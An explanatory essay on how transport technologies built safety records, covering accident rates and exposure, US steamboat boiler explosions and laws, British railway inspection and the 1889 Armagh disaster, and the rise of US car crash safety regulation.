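# How New Technologies Build a Safety Record, and Why Their Risks Are Hard to Know in Advance

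## What a safety record is and how one is built

Most technologies that carry people were far more dangerous when they were new than they are now. Railways, cars and airliners became safer largely because people studied their failures and changed designs, rules and habits in response. That took decades in each case, and people had to set up arrangements such as a reliable count of deaths, investigators with access to the wreckage, and officials who could force an operator to change how it worked. Artificial intelligence is at the start of the same process, with a short record of failures and little agreement about how far the older cases apply.

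### Accidents, near misses and rates

An accident is an event in which a technology's failure or misuse causes death, injury or serious damage. A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not. Often only luck separates the two. *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998), a National Research Council study for the US aviation regulator, gives an example. An airliner's equipment malfunctions, the weather turns, the crew loses track of its situation, and the aircraft takes too long to slow down after landing. If the runway is short and ends at water, the result may be a catastrophe and a full investigation. If the runway ends in grass, the aircraft rolls off with minor damage and only people in aviation hear of it. If the runway is long, the aircraft stops in time and perhaps nobody files a report, although the same things went wrong.

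A failure mode is a particular way a system can fail. For example, a boiler plate can overheat and tear, or a safety valve can rust shut.

A count of accidents means little without the exposure, which is the amount of use during which they happened. Dividing accidents by exposure gives the accident rate, though many published rates count deaths instead. People measure exposure in trips, miles or hours, and the choice of unit can change which of two services looks safer, as these invented figures for an airline and a city bus company show.

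| | Airline | City bus |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger trips | 10 million | 10 million |
| Average trip | 1,000 miles, 2 hours | 10 miles, half an hour |
| Deaths | 10 | 1 |
| Deaths per million trips | 1 | 0.1 |
| Deaths per billion passenger-miles | 1 | 10 |
| Deaths per million passenger-hours | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The bus is ten times safer per trip and also safer per hour, but the airline is ten times safer per mile. All three rates are correct. A traveller with a fixed distance to cover needs the rate per mile, while an engineer who suspects that most of the danger lies in take-off and landing learns more from the rate per trip. In a real comparison, the National Research Council put the accident rate of small US commuter operators at three to eight times that of the big jet airlines, depending on the measure.

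People mix up two meanings of "safety record". One is the accident rate over past use, and the other is what is known about how a technology fails and how to prevent it. A technology can have one without the other. American steamboat boilers burst much less often per mile in the mid-1840s than in the mid-1820s, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), yet the people who ran them still disagreed about why they burst. The opposite happens when someone has worked out the cause of accidents and how to prevent them, but operators carry on as before. A technology that hardly anyone has used may have neither accidents nor known faults, and how much its lack of accidents proves is a separate statistical question.

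Ignorance about danger also takes two forms. In the first, people know a hazard exists but not how often it occurs. Anyone who boarded a steamboat in 1825 knew that boilers exploded, but nobody knew how often per mile because nobody had added up the miles. Historians produced usable estimates only in the 1970s. In the second, nobody has thought of the hazard, so nobody counts it or tests for it, and it usually enters the record only when it happens.

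### The learning cycle

Knowledge of what fails, and of what prevents it, grows through a cycle of six steps.

1. Use. People run the technology in real conditions, for long enough and in enough different places that its faults can appear. Light use, or use only in easy conditions, leaves them hidden.
2. Failure. Something goes wrong. Investigators learn fastest from failures that are common enough to show a pattern and small enough to leave evidence and witnesses. A very rare failure gives them a single case to reason from.
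3. Detection. Somebody has to notice the failure and tell people who can act on it. Fatal accidents rarely escape notice, but near misses do. The National Research Council found that reports of them often depended on the staff involved, who might suffer for reporting, and that organisations did not agree on what to report.
4. Investigation. This takes evidence, skill, time and some independence from whoever may be to blame. It can stop too soon. In US accidents that destroyed an airliner, the same study found just under four contributing events on average and as many as twenty in some cases, so an investigator who names one main cause may leave the others in place for the next flight.
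5. Remedy. Someone turns the finding into a change of design, rule or training. The change may not work, it may bring a hazard of its own, or the people who have to live with it may hate it enough to disable it.
6. Enforcement. The change has to reach the whole industry, including operators who have had no accident and see no reason to pay. That needs somebody with the power to refuse a licence, an insurance policy or a contract. Inspectors may lack that power, or the competence to use it, or they may earn their living from the people they inspect.

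Then the cycle starts again, because a remedy is itself something new in use.

### Steamboat boilers, 1816 to 1860

In the United States, one such cycle took about thirty-six years for steamboat boilers. Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807. The first deadly boiler explosion happened in June 1816, on the *Washington*, near Marietta, Ohio. Over the next three decades, 185 steamboats blew up on the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries, where boats used high-pressure engines, and another 45 blew up elsewhere in the country.

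Nobody could say why steamboat boilers exploded. Many people blamed careless engineers. Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and "The Democracy"*, recounts an explosion that badly weakened this theory, because neither negligence nor any other theory of the time could explain it. Some believed that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. Others thought that fresh water pumped into a boiler full of overheated steam turned to vapour all at once. Western rivermen were sure that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler. Benjamin Silliman, a professor at Yale, concluded that the steam was too powerful and the materials too weak, which was true but gave no one a way to tell which boiler would explode next. The remedy depended on the cause. The threat of prison might be enough to prevent carelessness, but if ordinary pressure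 could burst weak iron, somebody would have to test the iron.

In February 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed about sixty people. The House of Representatives told the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to look into the problem, and his two agents met owners and officers who refused to help. Ingham then read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for promoting the mechanical arts, had begun its own inquiry. The institute had no money for experiments and planned to send out questionnaires. Ingham offered to pay, and the bill came to about $1,500. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, this was the first money the federal government had ever advanced for private research.

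Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, supervised the work. One committee built a small glass boiler, in which its members could see the water level, and an iron one three feet long. They injected water into hot, dry steam and found that the pressure fell, and fell further the more water they added, which refuted the flash theory. They also showed that water did not split into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler. In an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia, they gradually fed steam into a test boiler until it exploded, so a slow rise in pressure was enough to burst a boiler. A second committee, under the chemist Walter Johnson, measured how heat changed the strength of iron, steel and copper.

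The experimenters also identified a fault in the fusible plugs that French law required on steamboat boilers. These plugs were pieces of alloy that melted at a set temperature, which sounded an alarm or let steam out. The Institute found that steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the alloy, changing its composition and making the plug less reliable. Bache's solution was to enclose the alloy in a metal tube, so that it was exposed to the heat but not the pressure.

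The Institute reported to Congress in 1836 and 1837, recommending inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties. Apart from the version in its own journal, it printed only 500 copies, and Langlois and colleagues note that few people on the rivers knew of the findings. Some legislators seem not to have known of them either. In March 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce still attributed explosions partly to spray that turned instantly into steam when it met overheated vapour, the idea that Bache's group had refuted.

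By then Congress had passed its first steamboat law, in July 1838, about ten weeks after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed at least 120 people. Under the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, a boat's owner applied to a federal judge, who appointed an inspector, and the owner paid five dollars for each inspection. Inspectors had to give an opinion on whether the boilers were sound, but the law prescribed no test. Masters had to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped. Congress otherwise relied on the courts. An officer whose negligence caused deaths faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter, and in a civil suit the explosion itself counted as evidence of negligence.

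Very little of this worked. The Senate Committee on Commerce reported that some inspectors signed certificates without going aboard, taking the master's word that all was well. The law did not require a pressure test, so inspectors seldom if ever made one. Owners whose boats passed through several districts could choose the most lenient inspector on the route. Juries would not convict an engineer of manslaughter for ordinary carelessness. Mashaw counts eighteen federal prosecutions in ten years and nine convictions, and in six of those all or part of the penalty was remitted. The safety-valve rule may even have caused explosions. On many boats the main engine drove the pump that fed the boilers, so the pump stopped when the boat did. With the valve open as well, the water boiled away faster and left metal bare above the fire.

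In August 1852 Congress tried again with a law for passenger boats. Inspectors now received a salary, and every year they had to pump each boiler full of water to one and a half times its working pressure. This test finds weak plates fairly safely, because water barely expands when the metal gives way. The law also set standards for boiler iron and required two safety valves, one of them in a locked case. Engineers and pilots needed licences from the inspectors, who could hear sworn witnesses after an accident and take a licence away. Nine supervising inspectors met as a board at least once a year to write rules, and they collected accident reports from every district. In 1854 the board banned boilers in which steam pressed directly on the fusible alloy. The ban was based on a finding made in a Philadelphia laboratory some eighteen years earlier.

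Some remedies still failed. By 1855 the Treasury Department had put the Evans safety guard, a warning device built around a fusible alloy, on hundreds of boats. Engineers called the guards "intolerable nuisances" and felt the devices took away their control of the machinery. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) traces how this resistance ended the guard's use by the early 1860s. The guard apparently did not work well anyway. Ferries, tugs and freight boats also stayed under the 1838 law, despite the board's requests to change this.

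Deaths fell after the 1852 act, though the size of the fall depends on whose count is used. Official figures for the western rivers show 1,571 deaths in the five years before the act and 315 in the five years after it. Mashaw warns that the first number came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Even if the first number is halved to correct for this, deaths fell by about 60 per cent.

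Langlois and colleagues offer better evidence, though only for explosions, because they also have figures for exposure, measured in person-miles (one person carried one mile). Before the act, explosions killed about 100 people on the western rivers in 1835 and 256 in 1850, but traffic grew so much that the death rate was about a third lower in 1850. Their yearly figures add up to some 1,191 deaths in 1845–52 and 578 in 1853–60. Traffic grew by about 70 per cent between those two periods, so the death rate fell more steeply than the number of deaths, from 9.9 to 2.8 deaths per 100 million person-miles.

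Researchers disagree about how much of that was due to the law. The historian John G. Burke, in the 1966 article "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power", described an unregulated trade that failed until the government stepped in. In a reply to Burke, Langlois and colleagues used regressions and found no detectable effect from the 1838 act and a large one from the 1852 act, in addition to a decline in explosions per mile that had been under way since the 1820s. They credit better workmanship, as well as pumps that kept running while the boat stood still, glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler heads, which all spread shortly before the act. They estimate that if the old trend had continued, the explosion rate would have been more than four times the actual rate in 1853 and less than twice the actual rate by 1860.

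Their case is stronger for explosions than for deaths. By their figures, the death rate rose before the act, from about 7 per 100 million person-miles in 1839–46 to nearly 11 in 1847–52, because the average explosion killed more people. The later fall could mean that the act worked, but Congress acted after a run of bad years, and such runs often end by themselves. Still, the rate then averaged about a quarter of its 1847–52 level for eight years, which is a long time to attribute to luck. The yearly pressure test also targeted the weakness that the quarry experiments had exposed.

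## Railways: inspectors who could investigate but not compel

The steamboat inspectors Congress appointed in 1852 could revoke an engineer's licence, but until 1889 British railway inspectors had no comparable power over lines that were already open. For almost fifty years they visited wrecks, questioned witnesses and published their findings, but companies could ignore their advice. Their history helps distinguish two explanations for slow progress in safety: nobody knew what to do, or nobody could make the companies do it.

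### The first inspectors

On 7 August 1840, a train on the Hull and Selby Railway carried passengers and, on an open wagon, a large iron casting for a weighing machine at Hull station. The casting was too big for the wagon and stuck out over the edge. Near Howden it fell off and derailed the carriages behind it, killing five people. Jonathan Dunn, a railway constable, had noticed something hanging over the side as the train passed. At the wreck he found a half-inch-thick rope that the metal had cut through. According to Transport Policing History's *An Early Railway Accident and An Early Railway Policeman* (2026), the inquest jury called the deaths accidental but complained of "great and inexcusable negligence" in the packing and imposed a penalty of fifty guineas.

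Sir Frederic Smith also investigated the accident for the Board of Trade, the government department that dealt with commerce. He wrote the first accident report by a British railway inspector. He recommended, among other things, that the foreman of the goods department check wagons personally and confirm in writing that he had done so.

The UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act 1840* became law three days after the accident, too soon to be a response to it. The act built on the work of a select committee in 1839. It let the Board send inspectors to examine any railway, its stations and its engines. Companies had to give a month's notice before opening a line. If the Board asked, they also had to report their traffic and every accident that caused personal injury, so from the start officials could collect data on exposure as well as accidents. A company that wilfully withheld its returns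 faced a penalty of £20 a day. But inspectors could not order a company to mend a track or change a working practice.

Parliament expanded the inspectors' powers slowly. They gained the power to postpone the opening of an unsafe new line in 1842, according to *175 years making Britain's railways safer* (2015), a history by the Office of Rail and Road, the current regulator. They gained the formal power to investigate train accidents only in 1871, and until then relied on their general right to enter and examine a railway. However, the Earl of Dalhousie told the House of Lords in 1845 that companies had to report any fatal accident within forty-eight hours (Hansard).

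Nearly all the inspectors were officers of the Royal Engineers, the army's engineering corps. The 1840 act barred anyone who had held a railway post in the previous year from becoming an inspector, but it did not stop inspectors from leaving to work for railways. Joshua Coddington, an inspector from 1844, left in 1847 to manage the Caledonian Railway. Steamindex's *Inspecting Officers (Railways)* describes his terms there as very advantageous.

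### The returns for 1840 and 1841

In February 1842 the Board's railway officials published a summary of the accidents that companies had reported. The Peel Web's *Railway accidents* reproduces part of it.

| Type of accident and period | Accidents | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to the public, August–December 1840 | 28 | 22 | 131 |
| Danger to the public, 1841 | 29 | 24 | 72 |
| Victim's own negligence or misconduct, 1841 | 36 | 17 | 20 |
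| Staff, with no danger to the public, 1841 | 60 | 28 | 36 |

Deaths in accidents that endangered the public fell from 4.4 a month to 2. The officials were especially pleased that fewer trains ran into others ahead of them on the same line. They counted seventeen such collisions in the eight months to April 1841 and five in the following nine months. They gave much of the credit to the inspector-general's advice on fixed signals, better tail lamps, and timetables that kept trains apart.

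The drop is hard to explain by luck alone. If the monthly risk had stayed the same, a split at least this favourable to the later months would have happened by chance only about once in 250 times. But the officials were judging their own advice, and they may have chosen April as the dividing line because it made the contrast sharp. The earlier period also included a whole winter of fog and darkness, while the later one ended in January.

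A larger gap in the figures was in staff deaths. The officials admitted that this total was incomplete because the Board had not asked companies to report accidents that did not endanger the public. Even so, staff deaths were the largest category of deaths in the table for 1841. Railway work continued to kill far more people than passenger accidents did, and ORR puts the number of workers killed in 1874 at 788. Inspectors did not gain the power to investigate accidents to staff until 1900. The information also came from the companies, which had an obvious interest in describing a death as the victim's own fault.

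### Block working, interlocking and automatic brakes

Early railways kept trains apart by time. Staff held a train at a station until a set number of minutes had passed since the last one left. This works while the first train keeps moving, but if it breaks down around a bend, nobody behind it knows. On 23 December 1832, a train ran into another standing in fog at Rainhill, on the Liverpool and Manchester line, and killed a passenger. The moving train had left Manchester forty-five minutes after the other. Charles Francis Adams wrote in *Notes on railroad accidents* (1879) that, except in loss of life, this collision was almost exactly like one he investigated at Revere, Massachusetts, in 1871. By 1856 British inspectors were classing such accidents separately, as in the Board of Trade's *Chester and Holyhead Railway*, a report on a collision near Bangor that March.

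Block working keeps trains apart by distance. The company divides the line into sections, with a signalman at each end and a telegraph between them. A signalman may let a train into a section only after the next signalman reports that the previous train has left it. A train that breaks down therefore keeps its section closed until it leaves. The method prevents rear-end collisions if the signalmen understand each other and the drivers obey the signals.

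Interlocking guards against a different mistake. Points are movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. A signalman who could work points and signals independently might clear a signal for an express while the points still led into a siding, or clear two trains onto the same junction at once. In an interlocked frame, metal bars connect the levers, so the signal lever will not move until the points are in the right position and the conflicting signals are set to danger.

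Continuous brakes act on the whole train. Without them, the driver could brake only the engine and its tender, and guards wound hand brakes in one or two of the vehicles behind, so trains took a long time to stop. In December 1867, at Angola in New York State, the last car of an express left the rails about 1,200 feet before a bridge. Adams writes that the crew could not stop the train in that distance with the equipment they had. The car fell from the bridge, its stoves set it alight, and about forty-one people died.

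With a continuous brake, the driver controls brakes along the train through a pipe. In the simple vacuum type, the driver applied the brakes by sucking air out of the pipe, so they stopped working if the pipe came apart. In an automatic brake, pressure or vacuum in the pipe keeps the brakes off, and any break in the pipe puts them on. If a coupling snaps on a hill, both parts of the train stop. George Westinghouse patented an automatic air brake in 1872.

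### Armagh, 12 June 1889

Major-General Charles Hutchinson, who conducted about 1,100 accident inquiries, investigated the collision that finally made these three measures compulsory. His report, the Board of Trade's *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*, describes an excursion train from Armagh to Warrenpoint, on the coast, carrying about 940 people, some 600 of them children.

The engine had come to pull thirteen vehicles, but the train left with fifteen. Thomas McGrath had been a driver for two years and had never driven on that line. He objected to the load at first. By his account, the station-master answered that other drivers did not grumble. Staff then got a second engine ready to push the train uphill, but McGrath declined it.

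The excursion train left at about 10.15 and stalled eighteen minutes later, about 200 yards short of the top of a three-mile climb. James Elliott, the railway clerk in charge, decided to divide it so that the engine could take the first five vehicles to the next station and return for the other ten. Hutchinson later calculated that this would have saved hardly any time compared with waiting for the next train to push from behind.

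The excursion train had a continuous brake, but it was the simple vacuum kind, which stopped holding the rear ten vehicles when a porter parted the pipes. Only the hand brake in the last van and some stones under the wheels then held them. As McGrath tried to start the front portion, it rolled back a foot or so and bumped the carriages behind, which began to move. Their wheels crushed the stones. The guard and two passengers struggled with the brake handle, but the carriages kept gathering speed.

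The ordinary 10.35 train was already climbing towards the runaway carriages. It had left more than twenty minutes after the excursion, and the company's rule required a gap of only ten. Its driver saw the carriages and braked to about five miles an hour, but they hit his engine at perhaps forty. The last three vehicles of the excursion broke to pieces. Seventy-eight people had died by the date of Hutchinson's report, and ORR's *The story of HMRI* (2022) gives the final number as eighty. Staff had locked many of the carriage doors, as was common on children's excursions, and Hutchinson thought this had probably stopped some passengers from getting out while the carriages were still moving slowly.

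Hutchinson repeated the climb with the same engine, a train of the same size and enough weight to stand in for the passengers. An experienced driver took it to the top at a steady fifteen miles an hour. Hutchinson found that the hand brake on a similar van could hold ten vehicles even when the engine bumped them. He concluded that either the guard had not fully applied the brake, or someone in the crowded van had turned the handle after the guard got out to place stones. He held Elliott, who had given his evidence in prison, most responsible. Modern accident investigators avoid this kind of verdict.

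Hutchinson wrote that an automatic brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision, while block working would only have made it less severe. With the brake, parting the brake pipes would have locked the wheels of the rear ten vehicles, and the bump would not have moved them. Under block working, the 10.35 would have stayed in Armagh station until the line ahead was clear, but the carriages would still have run away. They would have lost some speed on the gentler slope and level track near the station, then hit a stationary engine or run into the goods yard.

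### The 1889 act

On 15 July the President of the Board of Trade, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, answered questions in the House of Commons about the Great Northern Railway of Ireland. According to Hansard, he confirmed that the company used block working on 23 of its 518 miles and owned no engine or carriage with a brake that met the Board's requirements. The Board also recommended a guard's brake vehicle at the tail of every train, but Hicks Beach said the Board had "no power to enforce this precaution".

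Parliament passed the Regulation of Railways Act on 30 August, eleven weeks after the collision. The Board could now set any company a deadline to adopt block working, interlock its points and signals, and fit passenger trains with continuous brakes that applied themselves if the connection failed. If a company disobeyed an order, section 2 of the Irish Statute Book's *Regulation of Railways Act, 1889* allowed the Board to take the company to the Railway and Canal Commission, which could enforce the order as its own.

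The Festiniog Railway was a small company that carried slate and passengers in north Wales. Festipedia's *Day Log/1890-11-14* describes how the company bargained over its order and estimated that compliance would cost £2,000. It argued that rollers and loose slates would break brake pipes on the low wagons that went into the quarries. The Board issued the final order on 18 December 1890, allowing one year for block working and a further year for interlocking and brakes on passenger trains. If the company kept to that timetable, it finished three and a half years after Armagh.

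### Was enforcement the slow step?

The case for blaming weak enforcement powers is strongest for block working on old lines, where inspectors knew the danger but could not compel companies to act. They had recognised rear-end collisions as a recurring type of accident by the 1840s. Hutchinson noted that the Board had for many years required block working on new lines, where it could refuse permission to open. The line at Armagh had opened in 1864, before that requirement existed, so the Board could only recommend block working there.

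Some remedies did not need a law. If the officials of 1842 were right, companies adopted tail lamps, signals and timetables within about a year, on advice alone. These were cheap, but block working needed telegraphs and signalmen along the whole route, and a quiet branch line might earn too little to pay for them.

The companies also had reason to distrust early equipment. In 1861, a signal at Clayton Tunnel, south of London, failed to go to danger automatically. The signalmen at the two ends of the tunnel then misunderstood each other's telegraph messages, and one of them let a train in while another train was still inside. Twenty-three people died, even though the tunnel already had a form of block working. Makers also sold competing brake systems, and a carriage fitted with one could not work with an engine fitted for another, so a company that bought early might have to buy again. The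 automatic brake dates only from 1872, so at most seventeen years of delay before the act can be blamed on weak enforcement, and some of that time went on working out which brake to trust.

Companies also argued that official approval would blur responsibility. If an inspector passed a design and it failed, the company could point to his signature. The Tay Bridge in Scotland shows the worry was reasonable. The inspector, Hutchinson, examined it before it opened in 1878 and wrote that he would like, if possible, to watch a train cross in a high wind. In December 1879 the bridge fell in a gale with a train on it.

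But leaving responsibility with the companies worked only if the consequences of an accident pushed them to act before the next one. The Great Northern of Ireland had faced that pressure for years and still had no automatic brakes. After the disaster, the man imprisoned was a clerk who had no say in which brakes the company bought. Adoption was delayed first because engineers needed time to make the devices reliable, and then because the companies with the most reason to avoid the expense held out until the law forced them.

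### The United States

American inspectors worked under similar limits. Adams spent ten years as a railroad commissioner in Massachusetts and used his accident reports to promote the Westinghouse brake, interlocking, electric signals and a stronger connection between carriages. He had to gather much of his information from newspapers because he knew of no accessible book on the subject. He still believed that after each new disaster "the whole world travels with an appreciable increase of safety", because public opinion and the courts held companies strictly to account. His own comparison of Rainhill with Revere counts against this, since almost forty years after the first collision, trains were still running into the back of other trains for much the same reason.

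Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act in March 1893, mainly to protect workers. Brakemen on American freight trains climbed over the roofs of moving cars to wind hand brakes, and stood between cars to join them with a link and pin. Many lost fingers, hands or their lives. The act required automatic couplers, and enough cars with power brakes for the driver to control the train from the engine. Railroads had until 1898 to comply, and the federal regulator later extended the deadline to August 1900. The British act of 1889 had required continuous brakes only on trains that carried passengers.

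Compulsion also solved a problem that better knowledge of the risks could not. American freight cars travelled over many companies' lines, so a railroad that fitted automatic couplers gained little until its neighbours fitted them too. Mark Aldrich's *Death Rode the Rails* (2006) traces much of the danger on American railroads to their economics, because companies with little capital built long, light lines for thin traffic. Block working cost more per train on such lines than on busy British ones, a difference that comparing only the two countries' laws would not show.

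### The record now

Britain's rail regulator, ORR, can now order improvements, prohibit dangerous work and prosecute, as well as advise. A separate body, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), has investigated accidents since 2005. Its *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) credits the separation of regulator, investigator and industry with "a little bit of inbuilt conflict".

In the year to March 2025, passengers made more than 1.7 billion journeys on Britain's main lines, according to ORR's *Rail safety* (2025). One passenger died in a train accident. RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig* (2026) found that one of the trains had run about 1,080 metres past where it should have stopped. Across all British rail networks, including the London Underground and trams, fourteen passengers and members of the public died from all causes other than trespass and suicide, many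 at level crossings or platform edges. Two workers died, compared with 788 in 1874, although the size of the workforce and the counting rules have changed since.

Trains passed 305 main-line signals at danger without authority that year, up from a low of 203 in the first year of the pandemic. Nearly all such errors end harmlessly, but on 19 June 2026 a train from Corby passed a red signal south of Bedford and hit a stationary train at almost fifty miles an hour. Railnews' *Bedford crash train had passed red signal* (2026) reported that the driver died and more than 160 passengers were injured. The following month, the chief inspector of railways, Richard Hines, wrote in *Chief Inspector's review* that the causes were still under investigation. He also wrote that the industry had been too slow to act on speeding trains, a separate hazard whose causes it understood well.

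## Automobiles: counting deaths and redesigning the car

The collision at Armagh killed eighty people in one place, and an army engineer investigated it. In 1966, road traffic killed about 139 Americans a day, mostly one or two at a time. A local police officer attended each crash, largely to decide whether somebody had broken the law. Often a driver had been speeding or drinking, and the officer's report gave that as the cause, which was true but had nothing to do with the design of the car. No national body examined the wreckage, so nobody was well placed to notice that rigid steering columns were crushing drivers' chests across the country.

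No country could have sent an inspector like Hutchinson to every crash, so the people who made cars safer counted deaths, sorted them by type of injury, and compared cars with and without a particular part. This method works only when accidents are common, as road accidents were.

### A century of road deaths

The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) estimates how far Americans drive, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates car safety. In the table below, the figures up to 2024 come from FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), and the last row comes from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026).

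| Year | Deaths | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 55 | 24.08 |
| 1930 | 31,204 | 206 | 15.12 |
| 1941 | 38,142 | 334 | 11.43 |
| 1950 | 33,186 | 458 | 7.24 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 737 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 926 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 1,260 | 4.41 |
| 1984 | 44,377 | 1,720 | 2.58 |
| 2000 | 41,945 | 2,747 | 1.53 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 3,026 | 1.08 |
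| 2021 | 43,230 | 3,132 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 3,294 | 1.19 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 3,324 | 1.10 |

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 16,750 deaths for the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles driven. The first half of the year is usually safer than the second, so this rate should be compared with the 1.05 for the same months of 2025. Over all of 2025, Americans drove about 91 million miles for each death, so self-driving cars have to cover a great many miles before they can be judged by their deaths.

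The oldest rates are rough. According to *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, by the non-profit National Safety Council, nobody estimated mileage before 1923. The council puts that year's rate at 18.65, while FHWA puts it at 21.02. Counting rules also differ. NHTSA counts only people who die within thirty days of a crash on a public road. The council's rate is higher because it also counts later deaths and deaths in places such as driveways. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* puts the council's rate for that period at 1.12.

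The death rate fell by a factor of almost five between 1921 and 1961, before any federal rule on the design of cars, and by a factor of about four and a half in the sixty-four years since. The later fall does not by itself show that federal rules worked, because the rate had already fallen as much without them. But progress had stopped by the early 1960s. From 1961 to 1966 the rate rose by 12 per cent and the number of deaths by 40 per cent.

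### From the crash to the injury

For decades, safety campaigners had tried to prevent crashes with driving lessons, traffic police and better roads. A few researchers instead studied what injured people during a crash.

Hugh De Haven became interested in crash injuries after he survived a mid-air collision as a cadet pilot in the First World War. He suffered severe internal injuries, which he blamed on his belt buckle. In 1942 he published "Mechanical Analysis of Survival in Falls from Heights of Fifty to One Hundred and Fifty Feet", a study of eight people who had survived such falls. One woman fell 144 feet onto a metal ventilator box, which crumpled by 12 to 18 inches. She broke bones in both arms but was able to sit up and ask to go back to her room.

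She survived because she stopped over a long enough distance. If air resistance is ignored, the average deceleration of a falling body, in multiples of gravity (g), equals the height of the fall divided by the distance in which the body stops. Her fall of 144 feet and stopping distance of 18 inches work out to about 96 g, compared with about 3,500 g if she had stopped in half an inch on concrete.

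The same calculation applies to cars, because a car at 30 miles an hour moves as fast as a body that has fallen 30 feet. If the car's front crumples by two feet against a wall, a driver strapped tightly to the seat slows at about 15 g on average. An unbelted driver keeps moving until he hits the steering wheel or dashboard, and if that stops him in two inches, he slows at about 180 g. De Haven concluded that designers could "package" people, using surfaces that give way and straps that spread the load.

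He later ran a crash research programme at Cornell University's medical college. In the early 1950s, the programme began collecting reports on car crashes from police and doctors. The data showed that people thrown from cars died far more often than people who stayed inside, although many drivers believed it was safer to be thrown clear. Carmakers then began to fit stronger door latches.

John Stapp, a US Air Force doctor, tested on himself how much deceleration the human body could withstand. In December 1954 he rode a rocket sled in New Mexico to 632 miles an hour and stopped in 1.4 seconds, with a peak deceleration of about 46 g. He lost his sight for a time but recovered. Many engineers had thought people couldn't survive more than 18 g, so strengthening seats and belts beyond that had seemed pointless. Stapp had also noticed that about as many Air Force personnel were dying in cars as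 in aircraft, and in 1955 he started a conference on car crashes.

William Haddon, a doctor and epidemiologist, turned the new approach into a general method, the Haddon matrix. *Using the Haddon matrix to explore medical response strategies* describes its rows as the phases before, during and after a crash, and its columns as the person, the vehicle, the physical environment and the social environment. Here is the matrix for an invented crash in 1960, in which a driver leaves the road on a wet night and hits a tree.

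| | Person | Vehicle | Physical environment | Social environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Driver is tired and has had four drinks | Worn tyres | Unlit bend, rain | Police rarely test for alcohol |
| During | Driver wears no belt | Rigid steering column, weak door latch | Tree six feet from the road | No rule requires carmakers to fit belts |
| After | Driver is 60 and bleeding heavily | Leaking fuel tank | Hospital forty minutes away | A funeral home runs the ambulance, with an untrained crew |

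A police report would probably cover only the top left cell, but a change in almost any of the twelve cells might have saved the driver. Some of those changes are easier than making every driver sober. The matrix does not rank the remedies, so someone still has to measure how many deaths each one prevents.

### The 1966 acts

In November 1965 Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*. He argued that carmakers knew how to protect people in crashes but chose to spend the money on styling instead. His first chapter attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, a rear-engined car whose suspension, he wrote, could make it swerve and roll over. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president apologised to him at a Senate hearing.

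That September, President Lyndon Johnson signed two laws. The Highway Safety Act dealt with state programmes for roads and drivers. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act gave federal officials the power to set standards for every new car, a power that Britain's railway inspectors had lacked for almost fifty years. Haddon became the first head of the agencies that later merged into NHTSA. The first standards took effect in January 1968 and covered seat belts, steering columns that collapse under load, and door latches. The maker certifies that a new car meets the standards. NHTSA can test the car after it goes on sale, but no official approves it beforehand.

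In 1975 NHTSA began a census of fatal crashes, the Fatality Analysis Reporting System. State analysts use police reports and other records to code details of each death, including where the victim sat, whether they wore a seat belt, and which part of the car was hit. The data are a poor substitute for investigating a single crash, but they let researchers compare thousands of crashes.

Faults in particular models are harder to find this way. The 1966 act required makers to tell owners about safety defects, and since 1974 makers have also had to repair the defects for free, but someone has to find them first. In the 2000s General Motors sold cars with an ignition switch that a knock or a heavy key ring could turn off, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. The resulting crashes looked like ordinary driver error. An engineer working for the family of a woman killed in one of the crashes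 took switches apart and discovered that the company had changed the switch without changing its part number. General Motors began its recall of 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

Published crash-test results put pressure on carmakers by letting customers compare the safety of cars. NHTSA began to publish results in the late 1970s and added star ratings in 1993, according to its *How Vehicle Safety Has Improved Over the Decades*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, started its own ratings in 1995. When people still died in cars with good ratings, its researchers studied those crashes and in 2012 added a test in which only the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a barrier. Some carmakers then strengthened only that side, so in 2017 the institute began to test the passenger side too.

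In *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026) estimate that these tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. All three work for the institute, and they credit its tests with nearly all the improvement in ratings. They also adjust little for differences between the drivers of well-rated and badly rated cars, although their results are close to those of earlier studies that adjusted for such differences.

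### How officials count lives saved

NHTSA's statisticians estimate how many people would have died without a seat belt, because nobody can count them directly. They do this in two steps, first estimating how much seat belts cut the risk of death.

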